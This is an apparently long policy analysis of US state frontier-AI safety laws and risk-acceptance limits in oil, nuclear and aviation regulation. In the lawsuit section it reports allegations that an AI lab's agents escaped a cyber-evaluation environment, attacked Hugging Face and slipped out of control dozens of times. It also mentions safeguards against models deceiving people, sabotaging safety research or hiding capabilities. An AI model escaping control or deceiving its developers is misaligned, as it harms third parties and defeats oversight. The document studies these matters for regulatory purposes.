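The stronger duty is to "comply with" the framework. Suppose Tarn promises to give only vetted laboratories access to any model in its top tier, then releases such a model to everyone. The release would break a promise under the Seoul commitments, but under SB 53 it would also be illegal, even if nobody had used the model to hurt anyone.

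An analysis by a California State Assembly committee called the bill a "very light-touch approach" centred on transparency, and much narrower than SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed in 2024. Even so, the July 2025 committee text would have required a developer to disclose when a model exceeded one of the developer's own thresholds. The final law has no separate duty to do so, but a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a new or substantially modified model.

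Readers of those summaries will often be able to tell that a model has crossed a threshold. But the duty applies only when a model is released, and some thresholds matter most before then. A model that speeds up AI research could cross its developer's threshold and stay inside the company for months without the public learning of it.

### Changes, reports and fines

A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If Tarn raised its top tier from 30 points to 60 on 1 March, it could release a 40-point model on 2 March and wait until 31 March to publish the new framework and its justification, when customers would already have been using the model for four weeks.

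This rule also requires no justification for a threshold that is lenient from the start. Tarn has to give reasons for moving its tier to 60, but it would not have needed any if its first framework had set the tier at 60. No one approves the justification, although a false one could breach the law's ban on misleading statements.

The law sends some records to the public and others to the state, mainly the Office of Emergency Services.

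| Record | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | Review at least once a year, with material changes published within 30 days |
| Results of risk assessments, in summary | The public | By the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Risk from internal use, in summary | Office of Emergency Services, confidentially | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies |
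| Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours of discovery |

A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. Investigators could therefore compare them with the published ones.

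Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and allows only the Attorney General to sue for it. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%. The Act doesn't define a violation, so a court might have to decide whether a month without a promised safeguard is one violation or thirty.

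Outsiders will rarely know whether a company has followed its framework, so the law relies partly on employees to report violations. If employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents have reasonable cause to believe that a developer has violated the Act, the developer may not retaliate against them for telling the Attorney General. This protection is more useful when the framework is precise, because an employee can identify the specific commitment that the company broke.

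### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The new California law had its first public test in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had violated the law. According to Fortune (2026), the group pointed out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to keep models with High cyber capability from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before releasing the model.

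OpenAI replied that The Midas Project had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the rule in the safety report it published with the model, writing that the extra safeguards are needed only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to pursue a long task without human direction.

Write *H* for High cyber capability and *A* for long-range autonomy. The two readings are:

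- if *H*, add the misalignment safeguards (The Midas Project);
- if *H* and *A*, add the misalignment safeguards (OpenAI).

| Model | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| *H* and *A* | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| *H* without *A* | Safeguards required | Not required |
| Neither, or *A* alone | Not required | Not required |

The readings differ only for a model that is good at hacking but can't work alone for long. OpenAI's defence therefore depends on GPT-5.3-Codex being such a model. But "long-range" could mean an hour or a month, so the second condition needs its own threshold.

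OpenAI's rule also needs a burden of proof for autonomy. If OpenAI applied its usual "cannot rule out" standard, it would have to add the safeguards unless it could show the model lacked autonomy. If it instead waited for proof of autonomy, it could release the model without them, and would be applying a much less cautious standard to the second half of its rule than to the first.

Before 2026, this would have been an argument about whether OpenAI had kept its commitments, but under SB 53 it raises at least three legal questions.

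To decide what OpenAI's framework required, a court could ask what the company meant or what a reasonable reader would have understood. The second test seems fairer, since the law requires companies to publish their frameworks so that outsiders can see what they have promised. But a judge may hesitate to penalise a company for following a plausible reading of an unclear sentence.

If OpenAI's clarification only explained the existing rule, OpenAI didn't need to do anything further. If it added a new condition, it may have been a material modification, and OpenAI would have had to publish the modified framework and justify the change within 30 days. A sentence in a report about one model probably doesn't meet those requirements.

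The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, but exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The duty to comply has no such exemption. Ambiguous wording could therefore protect OpenAI from a charge of misleading people, but the company could still be accused of breaking its own rule.

OpenAI called the model High as a precaution. If the rule is enforced strictly, so that this label alone creates legal duties, a company that is unsure about its next model has a reason to choose the lower label. The law would be easier to defend if it also penalised unreasonable classifications, but SB 53 leaves classification to the developer's own framework.

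The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, does not appear to have responded publicly to the complaint. No court has decided which reading is correct.

### The suit that California brought instead

Bonta did sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but over the Hugging Face break-in. He had opened a formal investigation and then served a subpoena in late September. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) said his office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws.

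The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

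These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the state's account. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the company's spokesperson said the suit appears to single OpenAI out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He listed the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. The state's lawyers say OpenAI answered their subpoenas mostly with public information. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office believes the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg".

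SB 53 would have suited this case poorly because its only remedy for a breach of the framework is a fine, whereas Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. The Act leaves other remedies intact, so he could seek these under other laws.

Its definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. A stolen model or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if the harm has occurred. As far as anyone has reported, the break-in injured nobody and cost much less than $1 billion. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to elicit it. The break-in might qualify because the agents were in a cyber evaluation, not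 a test of deception, but OpenAI could argue that it doesn't. Dozens of other escapes could raise the same question, and the company still wouldn't clearly have broken a duty to report any of them.

Another advantage of the nuisance claim for the state is that OpenAI can't defend against it by showing that it followed its framework, because the claim concerns the danger OpenAI created. The claim that OpenAI misled people still depends on what the company said.

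### New York removes a ban on unreasonable risk

New York nearly adopted a rule of this kind for AI. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm but not unreasonable risk, according to JD Supra, so regulators or courts would have had to decide where the limit lay. Companies could have faced penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and up to $30 million for later ones, according to the privacy association IAPP.

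Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the condition that the legislature would amend it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendments brought the Act close to SB 53. They removed the ban on unreasonable risk and a requirement for annual independent audits (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

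The lenient version of Tarn shows how much this changed. It puts its top tier at 60 points of uplift and uses weak safeguards when it releases a model that scores 50. Under the original Act, New York could have argued that the release was unreasonably dangerous, and Tarn's framework would have been only evidence of what the company thought. Under the amended Act, the state has to find something in the framework that Tarn failed to do, and Tarn followed it exactly.

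Because New York dropped the ban, no provision of the Act limits the level of risk itself. There were respectable reasons to drop it. Developers can't easily predict what a jury will consider unreasonable, and almost any release will look unreasonable after a disaster. Courts would also have had to estimate risks that specialists can't estimate well. But courts judge reasonable care in many other industries with imperfect evidence, and New York could have kept the ban and defined it more closely.

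Unlike California's law, New York's Act still creates an office to administer it, within the state's Department of Financial Services and with the power to make rules. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers must publish how they set their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The office could perhaps require enough detail for readers to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. It seems less likely that the office could set a maximum level of risk, since lawmakers had just removed one from the statute.

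### Illinois adds an auditor

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*), and Illinois followed it closely. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). As in California, large developers must publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also hire an independent third party to audit them every year, which neither California nor New York requires.

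Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audits start a year later, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and so do the provisions on frameworks, according to Wilson Sonsini. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The Illinois audit seems to cover whether developers adhere to their frameworks, not whether the thresholds in those frameworks are low enough. Latham & Watkins calls it a "compliance audit", and Wilson Sonsini says auditors will assess whether companies comply. In *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the bill, described the auditor's job as checking whether companies "in fact adhere to their safety commitments". Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, however, calls it a safety audit of frontier models,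 which suggests that someone will examine whether the models are safe.

An audit of adherence is still useful. Suppose Tarn's framework requires it to test every model without safeguards, add 5 points to the score to account for abilities the test missed, and restrict access to any model that scores 30 or more. An auditor could ask for the raw scores, check that the 5 points were added, and check who had access on launch day. To claim it had followed these steps, Tarn would have to show the evidence to an outsider.

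The auditor could not object that the limit should have been 20. Tarn wrote the standard its auditor will use, whereas financial auditors check a company's accounts against accounting standards that the company didn't write.

In practice, adherence and adequacy are hard to separate. If a framework promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, an auditor can't confirm compliance without judging what is sufficient. The auditor could accept the developer's own view, but then the audit would add little. Or it could report that nobody can verify the promise, and several such reports might persuade a developer to write something clearer.

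An auditor could also have dealt with the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex sooner, by asking OpenAI which reading it used and whether staff had applied that reading before the complaint. But an annual audit might come many months after a release. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, which could favour audit firms that accept readings convenient for the developer.

Wisor expected developers to be able to use the large accounting firms, and thought that smaller research organisations such as METR might also do the audits. A good audit of a threshold needs both an accounting firm's skill at tracing a decision through a company's records and METR's skill at judging whether a test drew out what a model can do, because a company can follow its testing procedure exactly and still use a test that misses most of the danger.

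### California's rules for auditors

California regulates AI assessors without requiring developers to hire them, under two bills that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 provides for independent verification organisations that assess the risks of AI models and systems, and the state's Government Operations Agency sets the requirements they must meet. The bill takes effect on 1 January and its framework is voluntary, according to the office of its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

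An earlier, more ambitious version of SB 813 would have set up a commission to write two sets of standards for assessing AI models, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The minimum standards would have covered compliance with California law, and the advanced standards would have identified models that substantially exceeded the minimum and reflected emerging best practice.

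The advanced standards would have let assessors judge a threshold against something other than the developer's own opinion. A company with a lenient threshold could have passed the first assessment and failed the second. The label would have been voluntary, but it might still have mattered to an insurer or a large customer.

The two laws may still help Illinois, though they don't change what the Illinois audit covers. A developer that needs an auditor in 2028 could look for one on California's registry, and Illinois officials could be more confident that a registered auditor is independent.

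### Do these laws reward vague thresholds?

The main objection to all three laws is that they punish companies for breaking their own promises, so the company that promises least faces the least legal risk. If OpenAI's framework had required only "appropriate safeguards" for GPT-5.3-Codex, The Midas Project would have had much less to complain about, even though the model would have been just as dangerous.

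To see how strong this incentive could be, suppose one developer makes 20 written promises that an outsider could check and another makes two. Both are equally careful, with a 5% chance of breaking any particular promise in a given year. Because it made more promises, the first developer has about a 64% chance of breaking at least one, and therefore the law, that year (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64), compared with about 10% for the second.

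Companies can also keep their legal commitments separate from their other commitments. Anthropic has the separate compliance framework that Nathan Calvin criticised. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* three months after the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex and kept the Preparedness Framework in force. If SB 53 binds a company only to the legal document, the company could break its other, stricter framework without violating the Act. The state could respond that the Act defines a framework by its function, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. The Preparedness Framework fits that description whatever OpenAI calls it. But a company would reply that it has told everyone which document is its framework, and no court has settled the point.

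In its findings, the California legislature argued that transparency can advance accountability and competition and give policymakers evidence. If one developer publishes a limit of 60 points and its competitors publish 30, journalists, customers and legislators can ask why. This scrutiny works against a lenient threshold that is clearly stated, but much less against a vague one, because nobody can compare terms like "appropriate" and "acceptable".

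The EU's requirements might also improve the documents that the states enforce. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves both the EU's Code and California law, so California can hold OpenAI to the tiers that the company defines for the EU. This overlap is probably the best protection against vagueness at present, but it depends on companies signing the Code and using the same document for both.

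The low fines also weaken the incentive to avoid precise promises. In the example, the careful developer that makes 20 promises would expect to break one a year and pay at most $1 million. Few companies of this size would rewrite a safety policy to save that much, though they might do so to avoid an embarrassing lawsuit. But fines this small also fail to discourage developers from breaking their promises.

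Finally, the state can use general law against a company whose threshold is too lenient, as Bonta's nuisance claim shows. Companies gain no advantage under this approach by keeping their thresholds vague, but it is slow, and the state brought this case only after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company.

The objection seems right about the threshold a company first chooses. None of the three laws requires a developer to justify it, and a regulator who thinks it reckless has few grounds to act until something goes wrong. The laws are better at stopping a company from quietly abandoning a threshold or lying about whether it kept to one. If developers had to justify their first threshold, as California already requires for changes, they would gain less by starting with a lenient one, and the state would not have to set the threshold itself.

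### Federal attempts to override the state laws

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it, but Congress has not passed a law that does so thus far. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The Trump administration has tried other ways to limit state AI laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge these laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money. In February 2026, the White House wrote to a Utah legislator that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans. The bill died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill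 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the Commission has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The group says the same of the president, and it seems to be right, since an executive order is not a statute. But the task force could still ask a court to strike down a state law on other grounds.

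The main threat to the three state laws is a bill in the House of Representatives. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a June draft that would preempt state laws for three years. On 23 July, the draft's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers to disclose risks, submit to outside audits or report incidents. Those are the subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The word "new" might spare duties that already apply, but it might not spare Illinois's audits, which don't begin until 2028.

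Industry groups want one rule because following many is expensive for companies. That argument is weaker for these laws than for most, since their definitions and duties are nearly the same. The law firm Crowell & Moring calls them "essentially a national framework" in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objects to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

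The bill may now leave much more power with the states. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a redraft, but she has not released the full text. The redraft would turn the clause into a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal law would survive.

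That test could be hard for courts to apply to laws built on companies' own thresholds. If Congress required every developer to justify its thresholds to a federal agency but required no audit, Illinois's law would be stricter about checking that developers keep their commitments but would give them more freedom in choosing those commitments. A judge would have to decide whether the Illinois law was more protective.

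## Offshore oil, nuclear power and aviation: who sets the limit in other industries

Norway adopted an approach like California's decades earlier. Since 1991, its offshore oil operators have had to set their own limits on acceptable risk and judge their installations against them. British offshore law, American nuclear regulation and aviation rules all leave more of this work to a regulator. These industries have had much longer than AI developers to learn how company-set limits work in practice.

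### Norway's acceptance criteria

The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, known as Havtil, supervises safety on the country's oil installations. Havtil's *§ 9 Acceptance criteria for major accident risk and environmental risk* contains the rule and the official guidance on it. Each operator must set "acceptance criteria" for major accidents, such as large fires, explosions and oil spills. The criteria have to cover:

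- the risk to everyone on the installation, and to groups of workers who face particular risks;
- the loss of main safety functions, such as usable escape routes and a structure that stays standing;
- acute pollution;
- damage to third parties.

The operator must use these criteria when it assesses the results of its risk analyses. Under the guidance, a criterion is an upper limit, and the operator must always consider reducing the risk further even after meeting it. The operator also can't use a low risk estimate as a reason to ignore a specific safety rule. In the symbols used earlier, the operator chooses *r\**, shows that *R* ≤ *r\**, and then looks for ways to lower *R* further. California's SB 53 has no equivalent of that last step.

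In *Bør Petroleumstilsynet endre sine krav til toleransegrenser for risiko?*, the risk consultant Vinnem (2021) found that almost every operator had chosen the same limit for its average worker: fewer than 10 deaths per 100 million hours spent on its installations, on or off duty. For someone who spends a third of the year offshore, that is about a 1 in 3,400 chance of dying each year. Most companies allow 20 deaths per 100 million hours for the most exposed groups.

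In 2020, people spent about 55.5 million hours on Norwegian production installations, so the average limit would have allowed five or six deaths that year. (Vinnem puts the allowed number at about one death every two years, which doesn't fit his own figures.) These installations had two fatal accidents in the twenty years to 2020.

### Limits that nobody had trouble meeting

Researchers were questioning the criteria long before then. In *On the use of risk acceptance criteria*, Aven and Vinnem (2005) proposed a regime with no acceptance criteria. They thought companies would do better by looking for the most cost-effective ways to reduce risk than by comparing their results with a limit fixed in advance. A company slightly over a limit has to spend money to get below it, even if the same money would save more lives elsewhere.

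By 2021, Vinnem had found that the companies had left their limits unchanged for more than 20 years, while the risk had fallen almost tenfold. He estimated the current risk on production installations at just over 1 death per 100 million hours. That estimate includes the risk of major accidents, which recent death counts don't reflect because no major accident had killed anyone on the Norwegian shelf for more than 35 years. An ordinary platform could therefore become several times more dangerous and still be within its operator's limit. Vinnem concluded that the limits had little or no influence on how companies designed and ran conventional installations.

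Ersdal, a member of the regulator's staff, makes a similar complaint in *The regulation of the future without risk acceptance criteria?* He says companies carry out many risk analyses to compare the results with the criteria, even though the results are clearly well within them. He calls this "trivial" verification and would rather companies used the analyses to understand the risk and compare alternatives.

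Loose limits leave room for unusual designs that protect workers less well or cost less, and Vinnem assumes that companies didn't tighten their limits because they wanted to keep this flexibility. Ersdal writes that weak criteria are the right choice from a business perspective. The duty to keep reducing risk should have made up for loose limits, but Vinnem thinks a "good enough" attitude has gradually replaced it. He also describes "negative ALARP", in which a company uses cost-benefit analysis to show that it doesn't have to adopt a safety measure that is already accepted practice.

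The requirements that did shape new platforms came mostly from the regulator. They include free-fall lifeboats, extensive firefighting systems and a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year on the chance of losing a main safety function. Samdal's *Tilnærming til akseptkriterier i prosjekter og drift* describes the view from Equinor, Norway's largest oil company. People used to see work on the criteria as playing with numbers to hit a target. The industry has since been moving towards standard solutions that it believes meet the 1 in 10,000 requirement, so that engineers don't have to repeat detailed calculations when they already know the answer.

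### Replies to the critics

Haugen (2021), in *Refleksjoner fra en praktiker i akademia*, defended risk acceptance criteria, with reservations. He was responding to Proactima's *Bruk av risikoakseptkriterier* (2020), an evaluation the regulator had commissioned. He argued that many of the weaknesses it identified were faults in how companies manage risk generally. A company that treats a limit as the end of its safety work might be just as complacent without one. If the limits are too lenient, the problem may be that nobody updated them, not that they exist.

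Haugen also doubted that anyone could measure the effect of the criteria. Norwegian offshore safety improved greatly over 40 years, but too many things changed at once for researchers to isolate one cause, and they can't run a randomised experiment on an oil industry. This is a fair reason to avoid claiming either that the criteria failed or that they worked. However, a personal-risk limit almost ten times higher than the actual risk can't be doing much to keep that risk down.

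Haugen suggested that the licensing system had kept companies careful. Norway decides who gets licences to look for oil, and a company with a poor safety record could lose out in the next round. If exploration declines, that threat will weaken, and he asked whether this was a good time to remove formal limits.

Vinnem had come to a similar view. He had earlier proposed dropping the criteria, when a few large operators were willing to pay extra for safety. Since then, many smaller companies had entered the industry, and the fall in oil prices after 2014 had made everyone more concerned about costs. By 2021 he opposed dropping the criteria and wanted the regulator to set the limits or approve each operator's limits in its field development plan. His second choice was for the regulator to keep the rule and press companies to update their numbers, which might take months instead of years.

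The regulator then commissioned a comparison of four options, from no required criteria to stricter ones set by the state. In *Risikoakseptkriterier*, Aven, Metcalfe and colleagues (2023) warned that steadily stricter limits could lead to a game of numbers and would be hard to apply to new technology that is not yet well understood. They did not choose a best option overall, because the choice depends on how much weight one gives each advantage. Havtil describes the report as part of the basis for its further work on the requirements, but in January 2026 the rule still had its 2018 wording.

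### Britain, nuclear power and aviation

Britain rewrote its offshore rules after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. An operator must now write a safety case covering its major hazards, and the regulator must accept it before the installation can operate. The operator has to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the point at which further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. The operator cannot use cost to justify a risk above an upper limit.

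Vinnem reports that guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets this upper limit at an average individual risk of 1 in 10,000 per year for existing installations and 1 in 1,000 for new ones. He may have swapped the two figures, since it is usually easier to make a platform safe before it is built.

Norway's 1 in 3,400 falls between the two British figures, so a regulator's limit isn't automatically stricter than a company's. The countries differ more in what they require when risk is below the limit. British operators have to document the safety measures they considered, including those they rejected, while Norwegian rules require much less. Vinnem considers this documentation one of the strengths of the British system. A similar record for AI would let a regulator see which safeguards a developer had rejected and why.

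The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its safety goals on the risks people already face. Under its 1986 policy statement, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's risk of accidental death. A matching goal applies to deaths from cancer. If about 5 in 10,000 people die in other accidents each year, the first goal allows an annual risk of about 1 in 2 million.

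Nobody can measure a risk that small directly, so the Commission also sets limits on events inside the plant. One limits the frequency of severe damage to the reactor core to 1 in 10,000 per year. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend the same indirect approach for AI, with limits on dangerous capabilities instead of core damage. The goals guide the Commission's decisions, and a plant does not lose its licence solely for missing one.

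**Aviation** has the best-known number. Koessler and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. European guidance on the equivalent rule explains how regulators arrived at it:

1. Historically, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
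2. Failures in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours.
3. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible system failures that could be catastrophic, so each gets a hundredth of that risk, or one in a billion.

The limit therefore applies to each type of failure rather than to the whole aircraft. AI companies set their thresholds without this last step. Regulators could divide a total acceptable risk among developers, much as aviation regulators divided it among types of failure, so that if each company kept to its own limit, their combined risk would not exceed the total.

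| Regime | Who sets the limit | Limit | Who judges whether it is met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, risk to the average offshore worker | Operator | 10 deaths per 100 million hours, typically | Operator, under the regulator's supervision |
| Norway, main safety functions | Regulator | 1 in 10,000 per year | Operator, under the regulator's supervision |
| Britain, risk to offshore workers | Regulator | 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 per year | Operator makes the case and the regulator must accept it |
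| US nuclear power | Regulator | 0.1% of the risk of death from other accidents | Regulator, using analyses of the plant |
| Aviation | Regulator | 1 in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure | Manufacturer makes the case and the regulator certifies the design |

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The OECD has run an expert survey and a public consultation on thresholds for advanced AI. It then held a discussion with the UK's AI Security Institute at the February 2025 summit in Paris, where people from the nuclear and aviation industries met AI developers and officials. According to the OECD's account, participants thought these industries' limits would be hard to copy because there is little data on past AI incidents and AI models are general-purpose.

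Others at the meeting pointed out that nuclear power was also new when people started to discuss thresholds for it, which suggests that a regulator doesn't have to wait for decades of accidents. Engineers can estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. Vinnem makes a similar argument about new oil installations, which often combine familiar components in new ways. Where the uncertainty is large, he would use a wider margin.

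Estimating risk from the failure rates of components works much less well for AI, because a language model has no equivalent of a valve with a known failure rate. Its safeguards come closest, since a developer can measure how often a classifier blocks dangerous requests. But a published jailbreak can make a reliable classifier useless overnight, whereas a valve doesn't become more likely to fail because someone has worked out how to defeat it. Developers also release new models every few months, while an oil platform may stay much the same for decades.

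Ersdal has a useful test for whether to trust a number. Knowledge is strong if separate teams can choose their own methods and data and still get the same result. It is of medium strength if they agree only when someone prescribes the methods and data. When knowledge is weak, a risk analysis can give insight and help compare alternatives, but little more. Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI seem to be in the weak group. Two companies that count refusals differently don't even get the same test score for the same model, though a regulator could fix that by prescribing the method.

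For the strong group, he concludes that a regulator can replace the risk limit with a specific requirement, such as a type of lifeboat, because people understand the technology very well. Numerical limits are therefore most useful when a technology is moderately well understood, and AI may not be that well understood yet.

AI also differs in who bears the risk. Norwegian oil policy relies on cooperation between the state, the companies and the unions, so the people most likely to die on a platform have representatives who can object to a lenient limit. The possible victims of an AI-assisted biological attack could be anywhere, and most have no such representative.

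### Who should set the limits for AI?

One argument for letting developers set the limit is that they see a model's abilities months before anyone else and know which tests have become too easy for it. A regulator that fixed a score today might choose the wrong test, and companies would then focus on passing it. Aven and colleagues raise this concern about strict limits in the oil industry, where technology changes far more slowly. Another argument concerns responsibility. Under Norway's principle of internal control, the company is fully responsible for finding and controlling its hazards. If the state chose the limit, a company could blame the state when the limit turned out to be too high.

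Numbers fixed in law also go out of date, as the EU's compute threshold may soon do. Amending a law can take years, whereas a developer can revise its framework in a week.

But a company that can update its limit may not want to. Norwegian operators were free to tighten theirs at any time, but didn't for more than 20 years. AI companies revise their frameworks often, though Anthropic's changes show that revisions can loosen commitments as well as tighten them.

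The case for having regulators set the limit rests on who bears the losses from an accident. In *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, Abrahamsen and Aven (2012) use expected utility theory, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. They conclude that criteria set by the industry would not generally serve society as a whole.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard costs $50 million and removes a 1 in 100 chance of a $20 billion disaster. The company would go bankrupt after paying $2 billion, so its expected saving is only $20 million, while society's is $200 million. Even a careful, honest company would choose a limit that doesn't require the safeguard if it considered only its own losses, but society would want a limit that does.

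Competition widens the gap, because a developer that adds the safeguard also loses time and perhaps customers to those that don't. A common limit would place the same burden on all developers and let outsiders compare them. Norway tried to make limits comparable without imposing a number. Its guidance asks operators in the same area to cooperate on principles so that their criteria are comparable in form. Most operators ended up with the same limit for the average worker, but it was lenient, so comparing operators put no pressure on any of them.

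Regulators seem to have the stronger case for deciding how much risk is acceptable, and developers for deciding how to test for it. Knowing more about a model doesn't give a company special insight into how many deaths other people should tolerate. Participants in the OECD discussion noted that a precise probability can hide this value judgement, and most of the AI experts in the survey by Uuk and colleagues wanted third parties to set the thresholds. Still, a regulator with few technical staff could easily choose a bad test or set a limit that is much too high, and an official limit can be more lenient than a company's, as the British figure is.

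### A public minimum

As a compromise, the state could set a minimum standard and let each developer choose a stricter limit but not a more lenient one. If the law required restricted access for any model that gave non-experts 25 points of uplift in planning an attack, the figure that Raman and colleagues propose, Tarn would have to lower its top tier from 30 points to 25, and the lenient version of Tarn would have to lower its top tier from 60. Both could still choose a limit of 15.

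A legal minimum would protect against the worst thresholds without requiring the regulator to find the ideal one. It would also keep some of the benefit of developers' knowledge, since a company that noticed a new danger could act before the law changed. But the minimum would need a prescribed test, or companies could meet it by choosing an easier study.

Norway already has a version of this system, with official requirements for the most important protections and company limits for the rest. In practice, the official requirements largely determined the level of protection. A minimum for AI might likewise become the level nearly every developer adopts, so the state shouldn't set it very low in the hope that companies will go further.

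The minimum also has to keep up with the technology. Haugen suggested using the industry's current level of risk as the benchmark and letting a company exceed it only with good arguments that it can't do better. As platforms became safer, the limit would tighten without renegotiation. The burden of proof would also shift to the company, which would have to justify taking more risk than its peers.

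That idea suits an industry whose risk has been falling. If each generation of AI models is more dangerous than the last, a benchmark tied to the current level of risk would permit more risk every year. An AI version would have to tighten when developers showed that they could do better, and otherwise stay the same unless the regulator publicly decided to relax it.
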